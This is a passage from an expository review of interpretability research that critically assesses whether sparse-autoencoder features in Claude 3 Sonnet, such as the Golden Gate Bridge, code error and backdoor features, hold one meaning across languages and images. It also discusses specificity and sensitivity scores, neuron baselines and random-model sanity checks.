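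Templeton and colleagues do not report the bridge feature's rank before filtering, or what the unspecific features respond to in text. Some of these features may represent a real property of the input, such as being an image. Others may fire because of a shared component like the one in the toy example. The paper mentions no such filter for the Wikipedia test.

### Whether images are really unfamiliar to the dictionary

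The 2024 team considers the image results encouraging for AI safety. It hopes interpretability can help show whether a model that seems safe in training will also be safe in use, which requires features to keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs. The team writes that image activations are "in some sense *dramatically* off-distribution for the SAE", meaning far outside its training data, but that the SAE still generalizes to them. The team calls this observation very preliminary.

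A photograph and a sentence have little in common as inputs, but the activations they produce inside Claude may be more alike. The SAE receives only these activations, which are vectors taken from halfway through the model's layers. Claude, unlike the SAE, had learned to handle pictures during its own training. If Claude came to use one direction for the bridge in both pictures and text, a photograph of the bridge produces an activation containing a direction the SAE already learned from text. In that case, the generalization happened in Claude, and the SAE only had to detect the result.

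Work on other models makes this reading plausible. Schwettmann (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text Only Transformers*, notes that language-only networks perform well on tasks that combine text and vision once given a visual input, even with their own weights frozen. When Venhoff and colleagues applied text-trained SAEs to pictures in their small model, the features matched the pictures' content only in the later layers, which suggests that the language model's own processing brings pictures closer to text.

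On this reading, the dictionary works on photographs of the bridge because Claude had already learned to connect them with text. If anything, this supports the claim that the bridge feature is multimodal, because that claim is about how Claude represents the bridge. But it weakens the argument that a dictionary that works on pictures will also work on unfamiliar inputs in general. In a truly new situation, a model might use directions that the SAE's training text never activated, and a text-trained dictionary would have no features for them.

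If Claude itself aligns text with images, other methods of finding directions should also transfer to images. One such method is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a concept from a model's activations. Like a feature, it multiplies the activation by a template and adds a constant. A probe trained to detect the bridge in English sentences might therefore also respond to photographs of it. It could do worse than the SAE feature if its template also picked up incidental properties of those sentences, such as the style of travel writing.

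Templeton and colleagues compared a few features with probes, but their comparison doesn't settle this. They built each probe by subtracting the activations on negative examples from those on positive ones, usually with only one or two examples. They could not interpret any of these probes from the texts that activated them most strongly. They do not report testing the probes on pictures, and probes built from so few examples are a weak baseline. A fairer comparison would be to train a probe on, say, a thousand sentences about the bridge and a thousand about other landmarks, then run it on the same pictures as the feature.

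The closest published test had a negative result. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-NeXT, an openly available model that describes pictures. They chose pairs of classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, and tried to make the model describe a picture of one class as if it showed the other by adding a direction to the activations at all image positions. Directions computed from pictures worked. For example, when the researchers steered the model towards "pizza" on a picture of hay bales on a farm, it described a picnic. Directions computed from the class names, however, worked no better than random ones.

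This result suggests that directions found in text don't always carry over to pictures. But it concerns steering, and a feature can fire on a picture without affecting the output. Rajaram and colleagues suggest that text-like directions become common at image positions only in later layers, when the model no longer uses those positions. They found that setting all image positions to zero after layer 12 barely affected the coherence of the model's descriptions.

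The same could be true of Claude. Its bridge feature might fire at image positions in the middle layer after the text positions have received the information they need. Researchers could test this by turning the feature off at the image positions while Claude describes a photograph of the bridge, and checking whether it still names the bridge. The 2024 paper reports no such experiment.

### Errors that the examples could not reveal

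The paper does not give the reconstruction error on image positions. If the features explained, say, 20% of the variance there, compared with at least 65% overall, they would describe only a small part of what Claude represents about a photograph, and even the top-ranked feature might matter little.

Later work gives some reason to expect a higher error on images. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) adapted text-trained SAEs to a vision-language model by training them further. The SAEs adapted to image positions still had a higher error than those adapted to text. *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a similar gap and attributed it to a mismatch between the adapter's output and the directions the language model uses.

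The false positive rate, or how often the feature fires on pictures that don't show the bridge, is also missing. Even a low rate would matter, because so few pictures show the bridge. Suppose one photograph in 100,000 shows it, and the feature fires on all of those and on one in 1,000 of the rest. In a random sample of 100,000 photographs, the feature would fire on about one picture of the bridge and 100 pictures of other things. A hand-picked set with 50 pictures of other things would have about a 95% chance of containing no errors, so it would take a large random sample to distinguish this feature from a reliable one.

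A random sample would contain few pictures of similar bridges, which are the most difficult cases, so these should be added. The 25 de Abril Bridge in Lisbon is a red suspension bridge over water, like the Golden Gate Bridge, and the Bay Bridge is another suspension bridge in San Francisco. Weak firing on these would fit the feature's behavior in text, while strong firing would suggest that it represents a type of bridge, unless Claude had mistaken them for the Golden Gate Bridge. To avoid bias, the people who judge what each picture shows should not know how strongly the feature fired on it.

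### Pictures that contain words

A picture can also contain the bridge's name, on a sign or in a caption, and a feature might respond to that text. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes single neurons in CLIP that respond to one concept in several forms. One fires on images of Spider-Man and on the written word "spider", and another fires on the color yellow and on images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon".

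CLIP's neurons received these words as pictures of writing, whereas Claude's bridge feature also fires on ordinary text tokens. Still, the CLIP results show that units that respond to both a thing and its name existed well before the 2024 dictionary, and that writing in a picture can activate them without the thing itself. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes a finance neuron that fires on piggy banks and on the string "$$$". The researchers could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank by forcing this neuron to fire. They also found that photographs of handwritten text could often fool the model, and called this a typographic attack.

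If Claude reads "Golden Gate Bridge" on a sign, the bridge feature should fire, and correctly so. But a photograph with such a sign would add little to the Wikipedia test, because the name would again be present. This problem may be greater for the other showcase features, since scientific diagrams often have labels and stations have signs. The "Golden Gate" phrase feature was not among the top four for the bridge picture, which is mild evidence that writing did not cause the bridge feature to fire.

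A proper test would use photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge without any writing, plain cards with only its name, and photographs of other bridges labeled "Golden Gate Bridge". Strong firing on the unlabeled photographs would show that the bridge's appearance is enough to activate the feature. The mislabeled photographs would show whether appearance or text has more influence when the two conflict.

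Erasing the sign and running the picture again would be a more direct and reliable test of whether the sign makes the feature fire than checking which patches the feature fires on. Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, trained models whose image vectors fit a text-trained dictionary, and measured how often the patch with the strongest response lay on the object that the feature describes. With a CLIP encoder and a small language model, this happened only 20% of the time, compared with 93% for a different encoder, DINOv2. A strong response on the patch with the sign therefore wouldn't prove that the sign caused it.

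## Features for people and abstract ideas, and what counts as one meaning

The Golden Gate Bridge is a single object, so it is usually clear whether a text or picture is about it. Other features in the 2024 dictionaries respond to people, mistakes in code, or hidden ways into a computer system, and the limits of these concepts are less obvious. Whether such a feature has one meaning depends partly on how researchers describe it.

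### Features for famous people

Templeton and colleagues found many features for famous people, including Margaret Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin. They report that these features fire on descriptions of the person and on relevant historical context. Many of their country features likewise fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name.

The Wikipedia test did not show whether a feature can respond to a description without a name, and the person features only partly answer this. For example, a printed passage about Franklin's X-ray image has her name before it, in a link to her Wikipedia article. The feature could be responding to that earlier name, just as features could be responding to the English parentheticals in the Wikipedia articles.

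The evidence that person features respond across languages and images is weaker still. All the printed passages are in English, and the paper reports no test of a person feature on translated text or on a picture. It used the picture of Taylor Swift only as a filter. Anthropic's announcement names Franklin among the entities whose features it calls multimodal and multilingual, but the only example it shows in other languages and in a picture is the Golden Gate Bridge.

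It can also be unclear what a person feature responds to in English. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing dictionary features, lists two machine-written labels for one feature of GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI. One label is for references to Abraham Lincoln, and the other is for mentions of the name Abraham in historical contexts. Both fit a passage about Lincoln and the Civil War. A passage about Abraham Ortelius, a 16th-century mapmaker, would fit only the second label, while a passage about "the sixteenth president" that never names Lincoln would fit only the first.

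The 2024 team had to set a similar cutoff when it counted which concepts had their own features. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote a description of each candidate feature, and a human rater judged whether the description singled out the concept. A feature did not count as a Richard Feynman feature if its description mentioned mid-20th-century physicists "such as" Feynman, but it just barely counted if the description said "especially" Feynman.

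### The code error feature

The team tested the code error feature, 1M/1013764, more thoroughly than the other abstract features. The feature's response to the misspelled variable `rihgt` in a Python function fits many descriptions, from "errors in Python" to "misspellings". Each further test ruled out at least one of these descriptions.

| Input | Does the feature fire? | Description ruled out |
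|---|---|---|
| The same misspelling in C and Scheme | Yes | Errors in Python (too narrow) |
| "Turn rihgt" in English walking directions | No | Misspellings in any text (too broad) |
| `1 / 0` in Python | Yes | Misspelled names in code (too narrow) |
| `repeat("hello", -1)`, which asks a function to print a message −1 times | Yes | Misspellings and impossible arithmetic in code (too narrow) |

The last input doesn't cause an error in Python. The function loops over `range(-1)`, which is empty, so it prints nothing and finishes normally. Unless Claude wrongly predicted a crash, the feature therefore seems to respond to code that is probably a mistake, whether or not it would crash. The feature also doesn't need an error message in the input, since none of the test inputs shown contains one.

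The team found that the feature also activates on array overflows, assertions that 1 equals 2, and attempts to write to an invalid memory address. The team concluded that the feature represents a broad variety of errors in code. It did not claim that the feature covers all of them, and suspected that many other features represent different kinds of errors.

The English control is less precise than the others because it removes the code along with the programming error. A misspelling in a code comment would remove only the error, since comments don't affect the program. Another control would be a function that spells the variable `rihgt` everywhere, including in its list of inputs. That function is valid, so a feature for errors should respond weakly or not at all, while a feature for odd spellings in code should still fire.

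The team ran a similar comparison on another abstract feature, 1M/697189, which responds to functions that add numbers. In both versions of a short program, `foo` adds and `goo` multiplies. A third function, `bar`, calls `foo` in one version and `goo` in the other. The feature fires on `bar` only when `bar` calls `foo`. Both versions contain a plus sign and a multiplication sign, so neither symbol can explain the difference. The feature must depend on what `bar` does, which Claude has to infer from the earlier definitions.

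### Security features and pictures of spy gadgets

A backdoor is a hidden way into a program that bypasses its normal security. Feature 34M/1385669, labeled "Discussion of backdoors in code" in the paper's appendix, fires on discussions of backdoors. It also fires on pictures of hidden cameras, hidden audio recorders, jewelry with a concealed USB drive, and advertisements for keyloggers, which secretly record what someone types. The unsafe code feature, 1M/570621, fires on security vulnerabilities in code and on pictures of people bypassing security measures.

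On one reading, each of these features represents a single broad idea. The backdoor feature might represent something that looks ordinary but secretly gives someone access or information, such as a program with a backdoor or a clock with a camera inside. The unsafe code feature might represent weak security in general, whether an attacker exploits a programming error or a person climbs over a gate. This would be the more impressive result, because Claude would have learned an abstraction that applies to both software and physical objects.

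The other reading is that the backdoor feature responds to several related things, such as malicious code, surveillance and disguised gadgets, and that the broad description was fitted to them afterwards. For example, a USB drive in a necklace stores files and doesn't necessarily give anyone secret access to anything. To include it, we have to loosen the description from "hidden access" to "hidden function". Almost any group of related pictures will fit one description if we loosen it enough.

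A third possibility is interference, where Claude's direction for surveillance overlaps with its direction for backdoors. A hidden camera could then activate the backdoor feature without Claude treating the two as one idea. The 1M dictionary has a feature for spying on someone without their knowledge (1M/858124), and researchers could check for overlap by measuring the cosine between its direction and the backdoor feature's. The two features come from different dictionaries, but their directions can be compared because both lie in the same activation space.

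The pictures can't settle the matter because the team chose them by hand. A picture of jewelry with a hidden USB drive is an unusual choice, so the team may already have had the broad idea in mind and looked for pictures to test it. If so, the result would be a successful prediction, but the paper does not list any pictures that failed to activate the feature when the team expected them to.

Even on the second reading, the backdoor feature would not be polysemantic like the neuron that fires on cat faces and car fronts, because hidden cameras and backdoors are clearly related. But a feature that isn't polysemantic in this sense can still have more than one meaning. The English word "mouth" has related senses for a person, a river and a jar, and a reader who knows only that the word has appeared still has to find out which sense applies.

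### The transit feature, wormholes and through-holes

The same question applies to text that activates the transit infrastructure feature, 1M/3. Besides ordinary transport, the feature fires strongly on wormholes, the hypothetical shortcuts through space. It fires more weakly on assembly instructions that specify which through-holes to use for particular parts. Through-holes go all the way through a piece of material and have nothing to do with transport.

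Templeton and colleagues offer several possible reasons why a feature fires weakly on things outside its description. Weak activation may represent a concept that is less certain or only related. The dictionary may separate concepts imperfectly, or other features may interfere. The description may also be slightly wrong in a way that shows mainly when the feature fires weakly. They give the through-holes as an example of weak activations that are still somewhat related to the main concept.

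"Passages from one side to another" might describe the feature better than "transit infrastructure". It covers tunnels, wormholes and through-holes. It also fits the printed excerpts, which mention a bridge that every train line has to cross, an underwater tunnel, the approaches to bridges and tunnels, and an aqueduct. The through-holes, which are an error under the original description, would then be a minor example of the feature's one meaning.

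This new description has the same weakness as the broad descriptions of the security features, because it was chosen to fit already known examples. But it leads to different predictions from the original, which could be tested with a bus depot, which is transit infrastructure but not a passage, and a gap in a hedge, which is a passage but not transit infrastructure. If the feature fired on the depot but not on the gap, the original description would be better. Strong firing on both would suggest a still broader concept or more than one meaning.

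### How finely a dictionary divides a subject

The number of meanings also depends on the size of the dictionary. The 1M dictionary has a "San Francisco" feature that splits into two features in the 4M dictionary and eleven more specific ones in the 34M dictionary. All three dictionaries describe activations from the same layer of the same model. The 1M feature has one meaning if the relevant concept is the city, but a mixture of meanings if the relevant concepts are the more specific ones that the 34M dictionary separates. Researchers therefore have to say how finely they are dividing the subject before they can call a feature monosemantic. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) makes this a formal condition by defining monosemanticity relative to a set of concepts fixed at a stated level of detail.

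Dictionary size could help explain why the transit and unsafe code features are so broad, since both come from the smallest dictionary. It explains the breadth of the backdoor feature less convincingly, since that feature comes from the largest.

However, a larger dictionary does not always divide concepts into simpler parts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a first one to see whether those directions were sums of simpler ones. A feature for Einstein broke down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled features in smaller dictionaries.

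The sparsity penalty can produce such combinations. Leask and colleagues give the example of a model that represents three colors and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each color and one for each shape, and use two of them for a blue square. A large dictionary can have nine, one for each combination, and use one for a blue square. Suppose "blue" and "square" have perpendicular directions of length 1 and are both present at strength 1. Two separate features have a total strength of 2, while one feature pointing halfway between the two directions gives the same reconstruction at a strength of √2, about 1.41. The combined feature has a lower penalty, so training may favor it even if the model computes color and shape separately.

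An Einstein feature can therefore have one meaning for a human reader and still be a combination of several directions that the model uses elsewhere. Leask and colleagues did not study Claude, so it is unknown whether Claude's Einstein feature, 4M/1456596, can be split in the same way. They conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and recommend trying several sizes to see which suits the task.

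### Fixing the description before the test

The best way to tell whether a feature represents one broad idea or several related meanings is to write its description first and then test it on new inputs. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats every feature description as a hypothesis to test on new examples that fit it and on hard negatives, which look similar but do not fit. The tests should vary whatever the description implies is irrelevant, which is why changing the programming language was a good test of the code error feature.

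For the backdoor feature, researchers could set the description as "an ordinary-looking thing that secretly gives someone access or information". Pictures that fit would include a card reader with a skimming device inside and a door disguised as a bookcase. Hard negatives would include a security camera in plain view, an ordinary USB drive and a necklace.

If the feature fired on nearly all the pictures that fit the single broad idea and few of the others, that would support the idea. If it fired on cameras and computer equipment but not on the disguised door, separate meanings would be more plausible. Such a gap would not be conclusive, though, because of feature absorption, a known failure in which a general feature does not fire on part of its own concept. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this as a failure to learn hierarchies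 of concepts. If a more specific feature covered hidden doors, the general one might not fire on them even though its meaning included them.

A language model can help find inputs that a description gets wrong. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026), a language model proposes which pattern a supposed reasoning feature detects and then writes counterexamples. Some are texts without reasoning that are meant to activate the feature, and others are paraphrases of reasoning that had activated it. The researchers run each text through the model being studied and record the feature's highest activation. For the transit feature, the same method could produce descriptions of passages that nobody travels through and stories about travel without passages.

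Random inputs would be much less useful. Zhang and Wang describe a hypothetical feature that fires only on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of all tokens. If tokens were drawn independently, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of containing neither. We couldn't use such a sample to tell whether the feature has one meaning or two.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) presents a method that can give one feature several descriptions. The method collects texts that strongly activate the feature, groups them by similarity and labels each group separately. For the backdoor feature, it might return one label for malicious code and another for surveillance, and researchers could then judge how closely the two are related. But researchers choose the number of groups in advance, so several groups are not in themselves evidence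 of several meanings. Texts about the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, might fall into one group per language, all with the same label.

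## Scores for specificity and sensitivity, and the comparison with single neurons

Templeton and colleagues print only a few passages for each of their four showcase features, but they tested the descriptions on about 1,000 places in the SAE's training data where each feature fires. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model from the same family, scored how well the description fits each place. These scores measure specificity, or how often the concept is present when the feature fires.

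### Specificity scores from 0 to 3

Claude 3 Opus used a scale with four levels:

| Score | How the description relates to the text |
|---|---|
| 0 | It has nothing to do with the text |
| 1 | It relates to the text only vaguely, or to a part far from where the feature fires |
| 2 | It relates loosely to the words on which the feature fires, or to the text near them |
| 3 | It clearly identifies the words on which the feature fires |

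The team checked some of the scores by hand. When the four features fired strongly, Claude 3 Opus judged the text highly consistent with the description. The scores fell as the features fired more weakly and on related subjects, such as other San Francisco landmarks for the bridge feature.

The team's possible explanations for this drift have different consequences for monosemanticity. A feature's strength may represent Claude's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example of the concept the text is. In both cases the feature has one meaning that applies to varying degrees. If the SAE separates concepts poorly, or overlapping directions interfere with one another, the weak firing is noise around that meaning. If the description is slightly wrong, the feature may still have a single meaning that differs from its label.

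Some of these explanations could be tested with a text that reveals its subject gradually, mentioning first a bridge, then California, then the color orange. If activation strength represents confidence, the Golden Gate Bridge feature should fire more strongly with each clue. If the weak firing is interference, it should depend mainly on how much the feature's direction overlaps with those of other active concepts.

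Templeton and colleagues are not very concerned about the low scores, because the strongest activations affect the model's behavior most. They also observed that setting weak activations to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse. Their reasoning is fair for explaining what drives Claude's output, but it means that a feature has no single specificity score. Suppose a feature fires at strength 10 on 100 tokens, of which 98 fit the description, and at strength 1 on 900 tokens, of which 270 fit. Its specificity is about 37% if all tokens count equally and about 66% if they are weighted by activation strength.

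- Counting every token equally, its specificity is 368 out of 1,000, or about 37%.
- Weighting each token by strength, it is 1,250 out of 1,900, or about 66%.
- Ignoring the weak activations, it is 98%.

An interpretability evaluation in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's series of research articles, weights one of its scores by activation strength, so strong activations count more. Ignoring weak activations gives the highest figure here, but it also discards the 270 weak activations that were correct.

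The team showed Claude 3 Opus only text on which the feature fires, so an overly broad description would not lower the score much. "Famous structures" fits every passage about the Golden Gate Bridge, even if the feature fires on no other famous structure. The team also does not break the scores down by language. If one in 1,000 of the bridge feature's activations were on Greek text, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 37% chance of including none. High scores on such a sample are therefore little evidence of how the feature responds to Greek text.

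### How a specific feature can miss most of its concept

Suppose a feature fires on 1,000 tokens in a text collection, and 950 of them are about the Golden Gate Bridge. Its specificity is 95%. But if the collection contains 5,000 tokens about the bridge, the feature's sensitivity is only 19%, because it fires on just 950 of them. A researcher who reads only the text on which the feature fires would think it detects the bridge almost perfectly, because they wouldn't see the 4,050 tokens it misses.

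A feature can also have high overall sensitivity while failing completely in one language. If 4,950 of the bridge tokens are English and 50 are Greek, a feature that fires on 90% of the English ones and none of the Greek ones has a sensitivity of 89%. To support claims about multilingual features, researchers need to measure sensitivity separately in each language.

Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because it requires texts about the concept that researchers found without using the feature. Templeton and colleagues say such texts are difficult to generate without bias. For example, a model asked to write about the bridge might produce mostly sentences that name it, which are probably the easiest to detect. The team adds that a feature may represent something more specific than its description, in which case it would not fire reliably on texts chosen to fit that description.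 They expect this problem to grow as features become more abstract. Their only check of sensitivity was the one on Wikipedia sentences about the bridge.

### Anthropic's test of the showcase features

Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) described an attempt to measure the sensitivity of the same four features. For each concept, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a newer model, read 160,000 snippets of existing text rather than generated text. Each snippet was 128 tokens long, and the model rated its relevance to the concept from 0 to 10. The researchers then checked whether the feature fired on the snippets that were clearly about its concept. They used a lenient standard, counting a snippet as detected if the feature fired on at least one of its tokens.

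The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which has the best multilingual evidence, has no sensitivity score because a search of about 20 million tokens found too few snippets about the bridge. The other three features mostly did not fire on snippets about their concepts, even highly relevant ones. The table compares one snippet that each feature missed with the passages that Templeton and colleagues printed for that feature.

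| Feature | Passages on which it fires strongly | A snippet it missed | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain sciences | Recommendations of books and courses on neuroscience | Proteins that stop nerve fibers from growing through scar tissue | 10 |
| Transit infrastructure | Bridges and tunnels, often as bottlenecks | A ring road, and methods for building tunnels | 9 |
| Popular tourist attractions | Remarks by visitors to the Louvre, the Alamo and other sights | The design and history of Angkor Wat | 9 |

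The comparison suggests that some descriptions are too broad. The brain sciences feature may respond to people talking about neuroscience as a subject to study rather than to the content of neuroscience papers. With that narrower description, missing the snippet on nerve fibers would not be an error. The tourist attractions feature may similarly respond more to visits than to the places. These are guesses from a handful of passages, but they show how a feature could have one meaning and still miss most of the concept in its label.

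The transit feature is harder to explain this way. It did not respond to a snippet containing a question about building tunnels, although tunnels appear in several of the excerpts printed for it. The earlier alternative description, "passages from one side to another", does not explain the miss either, since a tunnel is such a passage.

Anthropic suggests that families of features represent broad topics together. When the researchers looked at text that the brain sciences feature had missed, they found another feature that tends to fire very close to the word "brain". For tourist attractions, they found that feature 1M/11480, which responds to the history of such places, fired on every snippet with a relevance of at least 9. The most sensitive features for the other two topics were less satisfactory, since one seemed to respond to experimental methods in studies of human subjects, whether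 or not the studies concerned the brain, and the researchers could not interpret the other.

If features come in families, one feature's low sensitivity does not show that the whole dictionary has missed the concept. However, the researchers could not account for all clear instances of the concepts with combinations of interpretable features. They concluded that features should be described more cautiously, and that in the worst case the dictionaries may not capture the breadth of Claude's knowledge of important topics. They presented all of this as preliminary, like results a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

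Families also complicate tests across languages. If the tourist attractions feature fired on an English travel forum but not on a Greek encyclopedia article, the cause could be the type of text rather than the language. A fair test would use translations of the passages on which the feature fires, so that the subject and style stay the same.

### Measuring sensitivity without a description

A feature that does not fire on text matching its description may be unreliable, or the description may be bad. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by testing features without using descriptions. For each feature, they collected 15 short texts on which it fires and asked a language model to write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires.

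They applied this method to a dictionary of about one million features for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most features scored well. But of 1,347 features with high automated interpretability scores, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were not the problem, human judges compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. The judges rated 79% of the failures "indistinguishable" from the originals, nearly the same as the 83% for real activating texts.

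Tian and colleagues also found that features in larger dictionaries were less sensitive, with average sensitivity falling from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with a million. The trend held for seven types of SAE, and the standard ReLU type, which Anthropic used for Claude, was among the least sensitive. The largest Claude dictionary is many times larger than any of these, so its features may be even less sensitive, but the models and training data differ too much to predict a figure.

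These averages are much higher than Anthropic's results would suggest, but the two studies measure different things. Anthropic's method tests whether a feature covers the concept in its description, while Tian and colleagues test whether it fires reliably on texts like those that already activate it. A feature that covers only a narrow part of the concept can therefore still score 100% on their test.

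Their method also excludes features that fire fewer than 15 times in two million tokens. This filter and a second one, which removed features that stopped firing when the researchers shortened the text, excluded 79% of the features in the million-feature dictionaries. The Golden Gate Bridge feature may well have been too rare to include. For rare features that seem multilingual, researchers could search a larger collection for texts that activate the feature and have a model translate them. The share of translations in each language on which the feature fires would be its sensitivity score for that language.

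### The comparison with neurons

An SAE would be of little use if its features only copied neurons that researchers could have inspected directly. Templeton and colleagues tested this by comparing a random subset of the features in the 1M dictionary with every neuron in all preceding layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3 with the feature. A neuron with a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation in the feature's strength. When the team read the texts for some of the best-matching pairs, the neuron and the feature had almost nothing in common.

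A neuron can respond reliably to a concept and still correlate weakly with the feature for it. Suppose a neuron always fires, with equal strength, on the Golden Gate Bridge and on eleven unrelated subjects, all equally rare. Its correlation with a perfect bridge feature would be about 1/√12, or 0.29. The low correlations show that few features have a dedicated neuron, as superposition predicts.

The team then compared how interpretable the two kinds of unit are, in three ways:

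- **Prediction.** Claude 3 Opus wrote explanations for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then used each explanation to predict the unit's activity on new text. The predictions were significantly better for features on average.
- **Specificity.** On the scale from 0 to 3, random features scored significantly higher than random neurons from the layer before.
- **Reading by hand.** The researchers read texts for 50 random features and 50 random neurons. The neurons seemed much less interpretable and typically fired in several unrelated contexts.

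This comparison is better evidence about typical features than the showcase examples, since the team did not choose which features to include. Neurons are a fairly weak baseline, though, because earlier work had already found that most neurons in language models are polysemantic, so features can be easier to interpret than neurons and still have more than one meaning.

Templeton and colleagues report no such comparison on multilingual text or images, so it is unclear whether features are better than neurons in this respect. One could test this by translating the texts that activate 100 random features and 100 random neurons, then measuring how often each unit fires on the translations. The test would also need unrelated texts in the same languages, because a neuron that responds to a mixture of foreign languages, like the one Bricken and colleagues found, could otherwise pass without representing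 a shared concept.

### Why a unit's top examples can mislead

Researchers usually begin to interpret a neuron or feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can go wrong in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ranked sentences from four collections by how strongly each sentence activated a given neuron in the final layer of BERT, an earlier language model from Google.

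For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from a collection of novels described people taking objects out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Any one of these collections alone would have suggested a clear meaning, but the three meanings were unrelated. Across the four collections, the neurons that the researchers examined averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each.

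The exercise was repeated with random directions, which there is no reason to expect the model to use. Two readers looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of those for random directions, and 14% of those made up of random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the effect partly to the readers, who sometimes saw patterns that were not there, and partly to how BERT arranges sentences. The model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction are often neighbors that share a subject. Each collection occupies a different region of the activation space, so a different group of neighbors lies farthest along the direction in each. The researchers also found some directions with a consistent meaning across collections,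 and they recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets.

The 2024 features are partly protected against this illusion. Templeton and colleagues scored activations at all strengths, not only the top examples. SAE features are also sparse, whereas the BERT rankings placed every sentence along a direction, whether or not the concept was present. The evidence from other languages and images also tests the features on different kinds of data. The bridge feature kept its meaning on a Greek sentence and a photograph, whereas neuron 221's apparent meaning changed even between collections of English text.

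However, the team chose those inputs because they were about the bridge. Bolukbasi and colleagues instead looked at the sentences in each collection that activated the neuron most strongly, and found its unrelated meanings that way. The equivalent test for the bridge feature would rank all the passages in large Greek, Korean and Russian collections, one language at a time, by how strongly they activate it. If the top passages in each language were about the bridge, the illusion would be a very unlikely explanation. If the top Korean passages were about palace gates, for example, the feature would have a second meaning that the Wikipedia sentence could not reveal.

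### Interpretable features from untrained models

If an interpretability score is evidence that a model has learned a concept, the score should be low for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), using Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each SAE and used each description to judge whether the marked parts of a text were where the feature fired.

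In many settings, the scores for the random models were close to those for the trained ones. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. Heap and colleagues also tested a control in which every occurrence of a word-piece received new random numbers as input, and its scores were near chance.

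The control suggests why a random model can produce interpretable features. In an ordinary random model, the token "bridge" always starts from the same vector, so an SAE can find a direction for it. Random layers can preserve this structure. If the input x is a sparse sum z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, then multiplying it by any matrix W gives z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + …, which has the same strengths along new directions. Heap and colleagues say random networks might also make their inputs sparser, but they don't determine which effect matters more.

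The random models' features tended to fire on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, while the trained models' features covered a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues take this as a sign that the trained models' features are more abstract, a difference that the usual scores do not capture. They conclude that a high average score does not prove that SAEs have found learned information in trained models, though they do not claim that SAEs fail to find it.

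The multilingual evidence is more valuable than the interpretability scores because a random network could give the token "bridge" its own direction, but it could not learn that the Greek "γεφυρα" refers to the same thing. The Chinese and Japanese names would be weaker evidence, because they share characters and so may share tokens. Running the Wikipedia sentences through a dictionary for a randomly initialized model would show how much agreement between languages comes from shared tokens alone.

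### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model as it was and made parts of the SAE random instead. In one baseline, they fixed the feature directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's templates, which determine what each feature responds to. In a third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the directions started at random and could move during training, but only as long as their cosine with the starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Most of the tests used Gemma 2 2B. The main comparisons were as follows, with higher scores being better:

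| Measure | Trained SAE | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a given concept | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact about a subject and leaving others intact | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen version is less random than the name "random baseline" suggests. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction perpendicular to that starting point. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so training can bring a soft-frozen feature far closer to a real concept than chance would. The stricter baselines did clearly worse on some measures. With the directions completely fixed, the SAE explained 0.58 of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts.

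Even so, the trained SAE's advantage in interpretability was small. One reason may be that the encoder in the soft-frozen baseline could still learn when each feature should fire, and interpretability scores depend on this timing. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that the encoder learns to choose from a large set of nearly random directions, but they do not claim to have confirmed it.

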